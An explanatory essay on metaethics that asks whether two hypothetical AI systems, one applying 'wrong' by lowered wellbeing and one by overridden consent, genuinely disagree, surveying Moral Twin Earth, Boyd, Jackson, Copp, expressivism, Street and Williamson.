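# Would two AI systems whose moral words track different natural properties genuinely disagree?

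## The question, and how a moral word could refer to a natural property

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could find out. One of its standing problems is whether people who apply the same moral word by different standards really disagree. If one person calls an act "wrong" and another calls it "not wrong", they may be contradicting each other, or they may be using the word for two different things. Since 1991 philosophers have argued about this mostly through a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, which imagines a planet where people use moral words much as people on Earth do, except that a different natural property guides their use. Two AI systems could likewise use the same moral words while tracking different natural properties.

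Suppose, hypothetically, that two AI systems, A and B, judge the same 1,000 acts. A calls an act "wrong" exactly when it lowers total wellbeing, while B calls an act "wrong" exactly when it overrides someone's consent.

| What the act does | Acts | A's verdict | B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers total wellbeing and overrides consent | 300 | wrong | wrong |
| Lowers total wellbeing only | 60 | wrong | not wrong |
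| Overrides consent only | 40 | not wrong | wrong |
| Neither | 600 | not wrong | not wrong |

The problem cases are the 100 acts in the two middle rows. In one of the 60, a man knowingly spends his savings on a hobby that makes him miserable, and nobody else is affected. In one of the 40, a doctor secretly vaccinates a patient who has refused the vaccine, and the patient is healthier for it and never finds out.

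If "wrong" stands for lowering total wellbeing in both systems' output, A has made no mistakes and B has made 100: it missed 60 wrong acts and condemned 40 that were not wrong. If the word stands for overriding consent in both, B has made no mistakes and A has made 100. But if each system's word stands for the property that system tracks, neither has made a mistake, and their verdicts are all true, even where they are opposite. The same 2,000 verdicts fit all three suppositions, so we cannot tell from the table alone whether A and B disagree. We also need to know the word's reference, which is the relation between the word and the property it stands for.

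### Naturalist realism

Philosophers dispute whether "wrong" could stand for either property. Naturalist realists think it could stand for a natural property. They hold that moral claims state facts that are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and that these are natural facts of the kind science can study. G. E. Moore attacked the idea in *Principia Ethica* in 1903, and most philosophers avoided it until its revival in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), it is now one of the most popular positions in metaethics, and possibly the most popular, though its supporters agree on surprisingly little about what makes a fact "natural".

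An old worry about the view is that no natural description seems to mean the same as a moral word. Someone can grant that an act lowers wellbeing and still sensibly ask whether it is wrong. Analytic naturalists reply that moral claims do mean the same as natural claims, but that the natural claims are so complicated that the equivalence is far from obvious. Synthetic naturalists reply that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property, and that we discover which property it is through inquiry rather than by analysing the words. Their model is the discovery that water is H2O, which nobody could have made by thinking about the word "water".

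Neither reply explains what makes "wrong" refer to one natural property rather than another. There are countless natural properties, and many of them overlap heavily in practice, as A's and B's do on 300 acts. A theory of what makes a word mean and refer to what it does is called a metasemantics. Väyrynen holds in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that a moral realist must supply one, and that it should predict what moral words would refer to in various possible scenarios as well as in the actual one. The naturalist cannot easily invent a special theory for moral words because, as Elliott and Isserow point out in *Moral Kombat*, if moral judgments describe the world, then moral words ought to get their meaning in much the same way as other descriptive words.

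### Water on Twin Earth

The thought experiment that most influenced the synthetic naturalists comes from Putnam (1975). *The meaning of 'meaning'* describes Twin Earth, a planet almost identical to ours, where some people even speak English. The liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain tastes like water and quenches thirst. The people of Twin Earth call it "water", but it is not H2O. It has a long, complicated chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ.

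Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same thing on both planets. After analyzing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ. Visitors from Twin Earth would likewise report that on Earth it means H2O.

In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. A typical Earth speaker and his Twin Earth counterpart (Putnam called both Oscar) had the same beliefs about what each called "water". They may even have been exact duplicates in their thoughts and feelings. Yet the Earth Oscar's word referred to H2O and the other Oscar's to XYZ, just as in 1950. So what goes on in a speaker's head does not by itself determine what the speaker's word refers to.

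On Putnam's account, a sample and a relation fix what a word like "water" refers to. A speaker points to a glass and says "this is water", assuming that the liquid in it is the same liquid as most of what the community has been calling "water". The word then refers to whatever is the same liquid as that. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their hidden make-up, which may take a lot of science to discover. Speakers can refer to water without knowing its make-up, and some can refer to a thing without even being able to identify it. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but held that his word "elm" still referred to elms.

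Suppose two modern chemists, one from each planet, are looking at a glass of XYZ. The chemist from the planet with XYZ says "that is water", and the other says "no, it isn't". Each statement is true in the speaker's own language, and once the chemists realize they use "water" for different substances, they have nothing left to argue about. If "wrong" works like "water", A and B could be in the same position over the secret vaccination.

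The 1750 case also shows that we can't safely infer what a word refers to from the pattern of its use. A system's use of a word *tracks* a property when the system's verdicts would change depending on whether the property was present. If someone had brought a jug of XYZ to Earth in 1750, the Earth Oscar might well have called it "water", and on Putnam's view he would have been mistaken. His use tracked something like being a clear liquid that tastes right, but his word referred to H2O. A's use of "wrong" tracks the lowering of wellbeing, provided the pattern would also hold for acts outside the list of 1,000. We need a further argument to conclude that A's word refers to the lowering of wellbeing, and naturalists have offered two quite different theories that might supply one.

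### Causal regulation

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, applied the treatment of "water" to ethics. Leaving degenerate cases aside, his account is roughly that a word refers to a property when causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The property then regulates the use of the word. Boyd had in mind ordinary processes in which people recognise the easy cases fairly accurately, pass on beliefs that are more or less true, and defer to those who know more.

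A moral word needs more than causal contact with a natural property to refer to it. Väyrynen stresses that the account also includes an epistemic condition, which critics often overlook. At least some speakers must be reasonably good at finding out about the property, and what they learn must affect how they use the word.

The condition still allows for a lot of error. Boyd observed that Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy even though they were massively wrong about the structure of space and time. He also held that when two communities define a word differently, this does not by itself show that they refer to different things. That matters for A and B because their working definitions of "wrong" are very different.

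Boyd proposed that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as health, friendship, cooperation, and control over one's own life. He thought that these goods, in moderation, support one another, and that social arrangements such as mutual respect and democracy help to hold them together. Which goods belong to the cluster is an empirical question. He left obligation and justice aside as derivative notions, so applying his account to "wrong" goes a step beyond what he worked out. Still, wellbeing in general and control over one's own life both have a place in the cluster, so on a view like Boyd's, A and B might each be tracking one part of a larger property.

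What "wrong" refers to when each system uses it then depends on how that system's verdicts would develop under further evidence and argument. If inquiry would keep A's verdicts close to the facts about wellbeing and B's close to the facts about consent, however long it lasted, then wellbeing regulates A's use, consent regulates B's, and the words refer to different properties. If better reasoning would instead move B towards A's standard, A towards B's, or both towards some third property, then a single property may well regulate both uses, and the 100 opposite verdicts reflect better and worse opinions about it. The table cannot distinguish these cases, because it records verdicts at a single time and causal regulation is a tendency over time.

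### Moral functionalism

The rival theory starts from what a community believes about morality. In 1970, David Lewis published a general method for defining a theory's terms by their places in the theory. Frank Jackson applied the method to ethics in the 1990s, and *Moral Functionalism* (Jackson and Pettit 2023) is a recent statement of the resulting view. On this view, ordinary people share a body of moral beliefs, "folk morality", which has three kinds of clause. Input clauses lead from nonmoral descriptions to moral ones (killing is typically wrong). Internal clauses connect moral notions with each other (perhaps what is best is always permissible). Output clauses connect moral beliefs with conduct (people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians).

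To turn this into a definition, write all the clauses as one long sentence $T(M_1, \dots, M_n)$, where the $M$s are the moral terms, and replace every moral term with a variable. An act $y$ is then wrong if and only if

$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n \, [\, y \text{ has } x_w \text{ and } T(x_1, \dots, x_n) \,]$$

where $x_w$ is the variable that took the place of "wrongness".

Suppose a community's whole morality consists of three beliefs: killing is typically wrong, no wrong act is permissible, and people tend to avoid acts they believe to be wrong. The method replaces "wrong" with X and "permissible" with Y, which gives the claim that there are properties X and Y such that killing typically has X, nothing with X has Y, and people tend to avoid acts they believe to have X. To be wrong is to have X. The definition contains no moral words, which is why Jackson and Pettit can offer it as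 a reduction of the moral to the natural.

Real folk morality has far more clauses, and possibly no property satisfies them all. Elliott and Isserow explain that the word then refers to the "best deserver" of the role, the property that comes closest to satisfying it, as long as it comes close enough. They also warn against the common misreading that "obligatory" simply refers to whatever acts a community labels "obligatory". The labelling is only part of the role, and a community can get some of it wrong. For Jackson, the beliefs that count are those of *mature* folk morality, which people would arrive at after removing the inconsistencies and the attitudes that do not survive reflection.

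What "wrong" refers to when A or B uses it depends on whose morality goes into $T$. If both systems' words belong to the language of the people around them, there is one role and perhaps one property that best fits it. That property need not be either of those in the table, since human folk morality has clauses about both harm and consent. If A and B each count as a community with its own moral theory, "wrong" probably refers to lowering total wellbeing when A uses it and to overriding consent when B does. But this holds only if each property also fits the rest of the role, meaning what the system infers from calling an act wrong and what it then does. Even if B intends to use the word as everyone else does, that would not settle what it refers to, because, as Jackson and Pettit insist, a speaker can intend to mean what others mean and fail.

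Boyd's theory and Jackson's can therefore yield the same pair of referents, but an investigator would need different evidence to establish them. On Boyd's theory, the investigator would examine how a system's verdicts respond to the facts over time, while on Jackson's functionalist theory they would examine all the inferences and actions in which the word plays a role.

### Disagreement, exclusionary content and verbal disputes

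"Disagree" has more than one sense too. People can be in a *state* of disagreement without ever having met, as when one astronomer believes that a distant planet has a moon and another believes that it has none. Disagreeing is also an *activity* that people carry on in conversation. Khoo and Knobe's *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* shows that the activity can occur without the state, as when two people believe the same thing but one asserts it and the other, trying to be polite, denies it. A and B work through their list separately, so until someone puts them in conversation, they could disagree only in the first sense.

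Khoo and Knobe call two claims *exclusionary* when at least one of them must be false. If Gabe says that 3,677 is a prime number and Amanda says that it is not, their claims are exclusionary. If Kara in Australia says "it's raining here" and Tim in Boston says "it's not raining here", both claims can be true even though the sentences look opposed, and nobody would say that Kara and Tim disagree.

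Disagreement does not require exclusionary content. In Khoo and Knobe's example, Cody says "let's get a coffee" and Sally says "no, let's get a beer". They disagree, but neither has claimed anything that could be false.

A *verbal dispute* looks like a disagreement but arises only because the parties use a word differently. Elliott and Isserow imagine people who call an action "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that "obligatory" actions promote fat loss and a longer life. If one of these people denies that giving to charity is "obligatory", they are not objecting to charity.

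In the doctor case, A's verdict is "not wrong" and B's is "wrong". If the word has one referent, these verdicts exclude each other, so at least one system is mistaken. If the word refers to lowering total wellbeing when A uses it and to overriding consent when B does, then A has in effect claimed that the vaccination did not lower wellbeing, B has claimed that it overrode consent, and both claims are true. As the case of Cody and Sally shows, that would not settle whether the dispute is *merely* verbal.

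### Four answers

The debate turns on four claims that cannot all be true.

1. A and B genuinely disagree about the secret vaccination.
2. They could not genuinely disagree unless "wrong" referred to the same property in both mouths.
3. If naturalist realism is true, "wrong" refers to different properties in the two mouths.
4. Naturalist realism is true.

The claim that disagreement requires a shared referent has a long history. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics*, trace it through R. M. Hare's example of a missionary and a cannibal who apply "good" to quite different things, including killing for scalps. Most people sense a real disagreement between the two, and many philosophers, including Hare, have inferred that they must mean the same thing by "good".

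Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who devised Moral Twin Earth, reject naturalist realism. They find it clear that the parties in such a case disagree, and they think the naturalist's theories of reference cannot account for this disagreement. In their 1996 paper, *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, the step is to treat moral words like the scientific names of natural kinds.

A realist can also deny that A and B disagree. On this view they talk past each other, as the chemists did over the glass of XYZ, and realism can still be true because each word refers to a real property. Boyd considered a similar possibility, in which human goods do not support one another and societies can balance them only in two or more rival ways. Moral words would then refer partly to one balance and partly to another, and speakers would have to separate the senses before they could settle their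 hardest disputes. Boyd thought this outcome would refute moral realism as philosophers usually understand it, but not a realist view of moral language. Jackson and Pettit likewise accept that some moral disputes may prove merely nominal, and they consider this a drawback.

Other naturalists argue that the two words share a referent. Väyrynen comes close to this view using Boyd's own epistemic condition. If two communities reason well from roughly true beginnings and their views converge, then very probably one property has regulated both uses. Väyrynen thinks it is no longer clear that they were talking about the same thing if their views never converge. If A and B do share a referent, at least one of them is wrong about the doctor.

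That leaves the claim that disagreement requires a shared referent. Elliott and Isserow reject it. They hold that genuine disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes and requires neither sameness of meaning nor conflicting propositions. For Khoo and Knobe, speakers disagree by making incompatible proposals about how to change the context of the conversation. On views like these, A and B could both have spoken truly about the vaccination and still disagree, for instance if A went on to recommend it and B to advise against it.

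## The view that they disagree, so naturalist realism is false

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare imagines a missionary who lands among cannibals with a grammar book. The book tells him which of their words corresponds to the English "good", and by coincidence that word is also "good". He applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. If "good" stood for a quality, as "red" does, the two sides would be describing different qualities, and a better dictionary would clear up the confusion. Hare thought that they understand each other perfectly well, because each side knows that the other is commending people and is surprised only by which people they commend. He concluded that "good" is primarily a word for commending, whatever qualities a speaker commends people for.

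Michael Smith put a similar case to naturalists who rely on causal theories of reference. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he imagines that we come across a "rather different community" whose members use "right" in a practice much like our moral practice. We cannot assume that the property that causes our use of the word also causes theirs. If it doesn't, then on a causal theory the word refers to different properties in the two communities. That conflicts with what Smith calls a platitude, that when one person says an act is right and another says it is not, they disagree.

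Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, denies that our judgments about such cases are evidence about meaning, but she first corrects Smith's description of them. Linguists usually treat the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money as two words, so saying that the other community uses "the word 'right'" already assumes that they mean what we mean. Dowell instead calls their word "R" and supposes only that it functions in their practice much as "right" does in ours. Likewise, A and B both print "wrong", but the shared spelling alone doesn't show that they are using the same word.

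### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons gave the argument its best-known form in papers from 1991 and 1992, though Sayre-McCord, in *Good on Twin Earth* (1997), finds roughly the same argument in Smith and in Simon Blackburn. Horgan and Timmons argue against a thesis they draw from Boyd and call *causal semantic naturalism*, on which each moral word rigidly designates the one natural property that causally regulates people's use of it. A word designates rigidly when it refers to the same thing in every possible situation. "Water", for example, still refers to H2O when we talk about a world whose lakes hold something else.

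They begin by supposing, in the naturalist's favor, that we discover that a single natural property regulates the use of each moral word on Earth, and that Tc, a consequentialist theory, describes these properties. (Consequentialist theories judge acts by their results.) They then imagine Moral Twin Earth, which has the same geography and natural surroundings as Earth. The people of its United States speak Twin English, and use "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, people and institutions. In the 2009 version, which Elliott and Isserow quote, speakers also use these words to reason about people's wellbeing, are normally disposed to act on their conclusions, and usually treat those conclusions as especially important when deciding what to do.

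The planets differ in which properties regulate their moral words. On Moral Twin Earth, these are the properties that a deontological theory, Td, describes. According to deontological theories, some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, for instance because they violate someone's rights. A's standard is a simple consequentialist one and B's is a simple deontological one, so the two systems differ in much the way the planets do.

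We could treat the situation like Putnam's case and say that the two peoples' moral words differ in meaning and that neither people can translate the other's. Or we could say the words have the same meaning and reference, but the peoples differ in moral belief and theory. Horgan and Timmons find the second description far more natural, and they expect other competent speakers to agree.

They see a contrast here with "water", since the two chemists had nothing to argue about once they knew that they meant different liquids. If "wrong" worked the same way, Earthlings who learned that a different property regulated the twins' use of it should also lose interest in arguing. But it seems that they would keep arguing. In their 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons imagine humans and Martians with different moral theories learning each other's languages and living side by side, and they are sure that the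 two groups would debate morality. Horgan and Timmons treat reactions like this as empirical evidence about meaning, comparable to a speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. They think such evidence can mislead but is often very powerful.

### From "they disagree" to "they mean the same"

Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, separates a main argument from a supporting one. Put together, and with "wrong" as the example, they run:

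1. Suppose that causal semantic naturalism is true.
2. One natural property regulates the use of "wrong" on Earth, and a different one regulates its use on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So "wrong" refers to different properties on the two planets, and differs in meaning.
4. Earthlings and Moral Twin Earthlings can genuinely disagree about what is wrong.
5. **If "wrong" differed in meaning between them, they could not genuinely disagree.**
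6. So "wrong" does not differ in meaning.
7. Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other, so causal semantic naturalism is false.

Line 2 is part of the story, and line 3 follows from it together with the theory. Geirsson complains in an earlier paper, *Moral Twin Earth* (2003), that Boyd allowed a cluster of properties to regulate each word and never required a single one. The correction is fair but hardly helps Boyd, because we can just as easily imagine a different cluster on each planet.

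Line 4 is the judgment about disagreement that the thought experiment is meant to produce. Only line 5 draws a conclusion about meaning from it. A difference in reference can remove a disagreement. Kara and Tim, for example, did not disagree about the rain, because "here" referred to Australia when she said it and to Boston when he did. But line 5 requires that a difference in reference always removes a disagreement, which Geirsson and several later philosophers deny.

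Horgan and Timmons also have a shorter argument that doesn't need lines 4 and 5. In this version, competent speakers judge directly that the words on the two planets mean the same. But this relies more on a kind of judgment that ordinary speakers have less practice making. People often have to decide whether they really disagree with someone, and much less often whether words in the languages of two imaginary planets refer to the same thing. Geirsson reports that the words seem to him to refer to different properties, and that the two peoples still seem able to disagree. This shows that someone can accept line 4 without being at all inclined to accept line 6, though one philosopher's intuitions don't refute the argument.

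According to *Milk, Honey, and the Good Life on Moral Twin Earth* (Copp 2007), Horgan and Timmons rely on Moore to show that no natural description is equivalent in meaning to a moral word, and on Moral Twin Earth to show that no discovery could identify a moral property with a natural one. If both arguments succeed, the naturalist is left with neither an analytic nor a synthetic version of the view.

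### A recipe against other theories

Boyd's theory is only one account of how moral words refer, but Horgan and Timmons think their method, which they call a recipe, works against virtually every naturalist account. They start with whatever relation the naturalist says fixes the reference of moral words. They then imagine a community whose moral words play the same role in its life as ours do in ours, but bear that relation to a different property, and ask whether we could disagree with its members.

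A naturalist might say, for instance, that what moral words refer to depends on the theory people would accept after ideal reflection, whatever guides their verdicts now. In reply, Horgan and Timmons suppose that all humans would converge on Tc if they reflected as well as possible, and that all Martians would converge on Td. If each side's words refer to the properties that its own final theory describes, humans and Martians cannot contradict each other about right and wrong. Horgan and Timmons call a theory of meaning *chauvinistic* when it ties meaning so closely to how one person or group uses a word that it denies real disagreements.

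Horgan and Timmons add that the same problem may arise between two humans, not only between humans and Martians. Putnam described his colleague Robert Nozick, a philosopher who believed that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible and objected even to public schools. Both men had thought hard about the question and knew the relevant facts, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that more reflection would have brought them to agree. If it would not have, the naturalist seems committed to saying that the two colleagues could not translate each other's moral words. A naturalist can insist that Putnam and Nozick would eventually have agreed, though nobody can check this. The naturalist cannot say the same about the Martians, because the thought experiment stipulates that they do not converge with us.

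The recipe applies differently to moral functionalism, because that view makes a moral word's reference depend on the role that a community's moral beliefs give it. Horgan and Timmons argued in 1996 that any such view faces a dilemma over which beliefs to include. If it includes a complete moral theory that only humans would accept, it is chauvinistic. If it includes only the beliefs accepted by everyone who understands moral words, those beliefs are not enough to pick out one property. Everyone may accept that no permissible act is wrong, and that what is right for one person is right for anyone similar in similar circumstances. People may also accept that right acts contribute to human flourishing and express equal concern and respect. Tc and Td could both satisfy all of these beliefs.

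In support, Horgan and Timmons quote Smith's earlier claim that we can use such platitudes only to tell when we are in the "ballpark" of moral reasons. Smith has since changed his mind on a closely related point. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says he was wrong to think that the content of moral views was vague enough to be neutral between utilitarianism and deontology, and he now thinks that basic features of the world favour a deontological theory. If he is right, beliefs that everyone shares might settle more than Horgan and Timmons allowed, which would weaken the second half of their dilemma.

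In 2009 Horgan and Timmons turned to Jackson's version of functionalism. As Elliott and Isserow describe the case, the people on the other planet have a folk morality that overlaps a good deal with ours but is perhaps more deontological. A human says that giving to charity is obligatory, and a visitor from the other planet says that it is not. Each statement is true according to the speaker's own folk morality, and functionalism seems to imply that the two speakers are talking about different properties. Horgan and Timmons add that, on this view, beings with a different folk morality would not have our moral concepts at all. They object that functionalism builds human folk morality into those concepts, and they call this "objectionably human-centered".

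This charge is strongest against a functionalist who takes every detail of human morality to be essential. It is weaker against Jackson, who lets a word refer to the property that comes closest to filling its role. One property could come closest to filling two somewhat different roles, and then the human and the visitor would be talking about the same thing. Horgan and Timmons can block this by making the two moralities less alike, but only up to a point. If the visitors' "obligatory" acts had as little to do with morality as vigorous exercise does, we would no longer feel that they disagreed with us. The recipe therefore requires two moralities similar enough that we firmly sense a disagreement, but different enough that functionalism assigns them different properties. Horgan and Timmons are entitled to assume that such pairs exist, but they have to find one for each version of functionalism.

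Sean Holland extended the method to theories that compare moral properties to colours, which depend on how observers respond to things. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* objects that Holland's version works only because he chose a theory that links value to such responses directly. So the method may refute one theory of this kind without refuting the others.

### Copp's attempted escape

In his *Milk, Honey* paper, first published in 2000, David Copp accepted that the two peoples disagree and tried to show that a naturalist can explain it. According to Gampel's review of Copp's book *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp replaces Boyd's theory of reference with one closer to Putnam's. On this theory, what a word refers to is determined by what speakers intend to refer to and which similarities among the samples matter to them. Copp suggests that when people use "wrong", they intend to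 refer to the property that they and most others in their community intend to refer to, and they are interested in whichever property is morally most important in deciding what to avoid.

The people of Moral Twin Earth have the same intentions and interests as people on Earth. Tc and Td are then two theories about what "wrong" refers to, and neither theory fixes the reference. A whole society can be mistaken about what a word refers to, as people were when they believed that heat was a substance called caloric. On this account, "wrong" has the same meaning on both planets, and at least one of them has a false theory of what it refers to.

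Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, answered that Copp's efforts only show how deep the naturalist's difficulties are. According to Gampel, they presented Copp with a dilemma. If he specifies the natural relation that links moral words to a property, they will describe a new twin planet whose words bear that relation to a different property. If he leaves the relation unspecified, nothing determines which natural property the words refer to, or even whether they refer to one at all.

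The second half of this reply seems right about Copp's first proposal. People who intend to pick out whatever is "morally" most important are using a moral notion to fix the reference of a moral word, and a naturalist still has to explain what that notion refers to. Copp himself writes in *Referring to Moral Properties* (2007) that a naturalist's semantics should determine in a nontrivial way which natural property each moral word ascribes.

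In that second paper he spelled out the relation. On his moral theory, an act is wrong, roughly, if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would best help the society meet its needs, which include physical safety, social harmony and peaceful relations with neighbours. Copp suggests that people on both planets intend their moral words to refer to what such a code requires or forbids. If they disagree about whether we may sacrifice one person to save five, at most one side is right. If A and B both used "wrong" with this intention, they would disagree over whether a society does better with rules that allow doctors to vaccinate patients in secret, and A's figures on wellbeing and B's on consent would both be relevant evidence.

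Gampel has two objections. First, if speakers' intentions already contain the theory, it looks like an analytic definition, whereas Horgan and Timmons were challenging synthetic naturalism. Second, it is odd to suppose that ordinary speakers have this particular theory in mind. A further difficulty is that we can apply the recipe again, starting from the intention. We can imagine people who use "wrong" for acts that deny someone what they are owed, and who say that such acts would be wrong even if the most useful code allowed them. They would still seem to disagree with us about charity and promises. Copp could reply that these people have no moral words, but that again invites the charge of chauvinism.

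### Verdicts as attitudes or plans

Horgan and Timmons think that philosophers should stop looking for a better naturalist theory of reference and work on some form of moral *irrealism*, which does without the moral facts that realists posit. The best-known irrealist account of moral language is expressivism, which holds that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude or a plan rather than describing the act as having some property. Hare held an early related view, that "good" serves to commend. Allan Gibbard has since developed accounts based on accepting norms and making plans. Such views explain Moral Twin Earth easily. People on both planets use "wrong" to condemn acts, and the properties in Tc and Td are their respective standards for deciding which acts to condemn.

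An expressivist would describe A and B in the same way. A condemns acts because they lower wellbeing, and B condemns acts because they override consent, but "wrong" refers to neither property. On this view, the two systems disagree about all 100 problem cases. No discovery about reference could show which of them is right, because to say that A is mistaken about the doctor is to take B's side on whether to condemn what the doctor did.

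Expressivists still have to explain how A and B disagree. B condemns the secret vaccination and A calls it "not wrong", but A does not call it obligatory. A doctor who left the patient alone would comply with both verdicts, so the disagreement cannot be that nobody could follow both. Expressivists therefore need "not wrong" to express a definite state of mind, such as a settled willingness to allow the act, rather than the lack of a view. They must then explain why being willing to allow an act conflicts with condemning it, without saying that one state represents as true what the other represents as false. Critics of expressivism have long raised this problem.

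For an expressivist, A and B can disagree only if they also have attitudes or plans, or at least states that play the same role. Horgan and Timmons specify that the people of Moral Twin Earth normally act on their moral judgments, but the table of 2,000 verdicts doesn't show whether A and B do. If "wrong" were only a label that A attached to records, with no effect on what A recommended or did, an expressivist would have no reason to say that A condemns anything. The two columns would then show only that A and B classify the same cases differently. An investigator who accepts expressivism therefore has to check how the verdicts affect advice and action before concluding that the systems disagree.

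Moral Twin Earth does not establish expressivism, even if naturalism fails. Ralph Wedgwood, a moral realist, is among the philosophers Dowell lists as claiming that their own theories have the advantage of fitting our judgments about such cases. Non-naturalist realists hold that moral properties are real but are not among the properties that science studies. They can say that "wrong" refers to one such property on both planets, so the people there contradict each other in the ordinary way.

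Non-naturalists still have to explain how both communities came to refer to the same non-natural property. Tristram McPherson presents Moral Twin Earth as a challenge to normative realists in general. In the thought experiment, one community's verdicts follow consequentialist properties and the other's follow deontological ones. If a non-natural property has no effects, it cannot have caused either pattern, and if it does have effects, non-naturalists must explain why it led the two communities to such different verdicts. Horgan and Timmons also argue, in *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992), that realists cannot explain why two acts that are alike in every natural respect must also be alike morally. A non-naturalist who says that A and B disagree about the doctor must explain what connects "wrong" to a single property in both systems, when wellbeing explains all of A's verdicts and consent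 explains all of B's.

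## The view that they talk past each other, and realism survives

A naturalist can accept that "wrong" refers to different properties on the two planets but deny that the two peoples disagree. On this view, A's and B's opposite verdicts on the secret vaccination are both true. The facts that make them true would be the same if neither system existed, so supporters think the view is still a kind of realism.

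### Whether this still counts as realism

Boyd came close to the view when he granted that moral realism, as usually understood, would be false if societies could balance human goods only in rival ways. He thought this was the most plausible way for his theory to fail. One complication he raised is that the beliefs a community teaches also shape what its members come to need. If one community raises its children to prize control over their own bodies, they may suffer a great deal as adults when a doctor ignores a refusal, while people from another community hardly mind. Whether a secret vaccination does harm would then depend partly on what the community believes.

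Boyd thought a realist could accept this, because the dependence is only causal. A false rumour of gold can lead people to build a road, but the road doesn't vanish when they stop believing the rumour. Likewise, moral teaching may create a need, but nobody can satisfy the need just by deciding it is satisfied. So what each community reasons about would still be independent of its theories and beliefs in the sense realists care about.

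Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), thinks such a view is not genuine realism. Her main argument is that natural selection has greatly influenced our evaluative judgments, and that realists cannot explain why judgments with that history would match independent truths. Naturalists seem to have an easy answer. If goodness is a natural property, perhaps we evolved to detect it, as we evolved to detect fires and cliffs.

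Street replies by asking what makes goodness identical with one natural property rather than another. Some naturalists answer that people's attitudes do. Peter Railton, for instance, proposed roughly that what is good for Ann is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If Ann changed so much that she would not want herself to want a long life even if she were fully informed, a long life would no longer be good for her. Street counts this as antirealism because Ann can change the evaluative facts by changing her attitudes.

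The naturalist can try to avoid this result by making "good" rigid, so that it refers in every possible situation to whatever our *actual* attitudes pick out. The good would then have been the same even if we had valued other things. But anyone can do this. A could say that lowering wellbeing would have been wrong even if its developers had trained it to condemn something else, and B could say the same about overriding consent. They would still be talking past each other, and Street points out that no standard independent of both sides' attitudes would make either sense of the word better. She thinks a genuine realist must hold that communities whose words track different properties can still use "good" in the same sense, and that an independent fact determines which of them, if either, is right.

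A naturalist who agrees to this faces the evolutionary argument again. To find out which natural property goodness is, we would have to start from our existing moral judgments, and for all we know selection has led us to track the wrong property. It is also unlikely that our ancestors left more offspring by detecting which natural property goodness is. Street therefore leaves the naturalist with two unwelcome options: let each community's word refer to its own property, or insist on a single referent and explain how evolution could have led anyone to it.

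In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), which reappeared in his 2025 book *Good as Usual*, Williamson argues that the first option is compatible with realism. He agrees that the two communities would be talking past each other. But Street defined realism as the view that at least some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, and both communities can state such truths. Their attitudes affect only which truth a given sentence states. If people had used the numeral "2" to mean three, "E = mc²" would have expressed something false, but energy and mass would have behaved just as they do now.

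Williamson then rewrites Street's complaint about "good" as a complaint about "water". The chemists of Earth and Twin Earth don't disagree either, and no standard independent of both environments makes one planet's sense of "water" better. But that is no reason to doubt that water is H2O. At most it shows that the word is *parochial*, meaning that it stands for something of only local interest. A parochial property can still be present or absent whatever anyone thinks. Even if wellbeing mattered only to A and consent only to B, it would still be a fact that the doctor overrode the patient's consent.

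He also gives examples of evaluations that don't claim to be universal. When a leopard chases an impala, a successful hunt is good from the leopard's point of view and bad from the impala's. Their interests conflict, but neither is mistaken. In a battle, each army may regard its own victory as good without thinking that the enemy has made an error. According to Williamson, the two communities could still dispute whose distinction is more natural, meaning roughly which comes closer to a real division in the world. If A and B had that dispute, one of them could be mistaken, but the mistake would be about the distinctions, not about the doctor.

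Street and Williamson agree about what the two communities refer to and that neither has made a mistake, so much of their disagreement is over what deserves the name "realism". Boyd's concession puts him somewhere between them. Williamson's reply works against Street's definition, but it defends realism about value in general, and a *moral* realist may want more. He acknowledges that many philosophers think moral words are meant to be universal, so that every responsible agent has an interest in what those words refer to. If these philosophers are right, a merely parochial "good" may not be a moral word. Williamson leaves open how far reflection could remove the parochial elements from moral thinking, as physicists have removed many from our picture of matter. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts the reply to Street but objects that truths of this kind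 would not settle what to do.

### Minds with another subject

The view is easiest to accept for minds very unlike ours. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, describes a species, perhaps biological and perhaps synthetic, that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members cannot say what makes a heap correct. In the comments, a reader observed that the pebble-sorters are talking about prime numbers, and that a superintelligent AI would easily see this even if they did not. An AI they built to make "correct" heaps would never make one of 8, 9 or 1,957 pebbles (1,957 is 19 × 103). Another reader replied that we too can tell that 8 is incorrect, and asked whether we would therefore devote our lives to sorting pebbles.

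Yudkowsky held that human beings and the pebble-sorters, who call a heap "correct" when it has a prime number of pebbles, are talking about different things. If a pebble-sorter calls a heap of 7 correct and a human says that nobody has any reason to build it, the human has not denied that 7 is prime. The pebble-sorters can still make mistakes. If they all believed that a heap of 1,957 was correct, they would all be wrong, because 1,957 is not prime. So their word could refer to a real property, and they could reason about it well or badly, even though nobody else cared about it.

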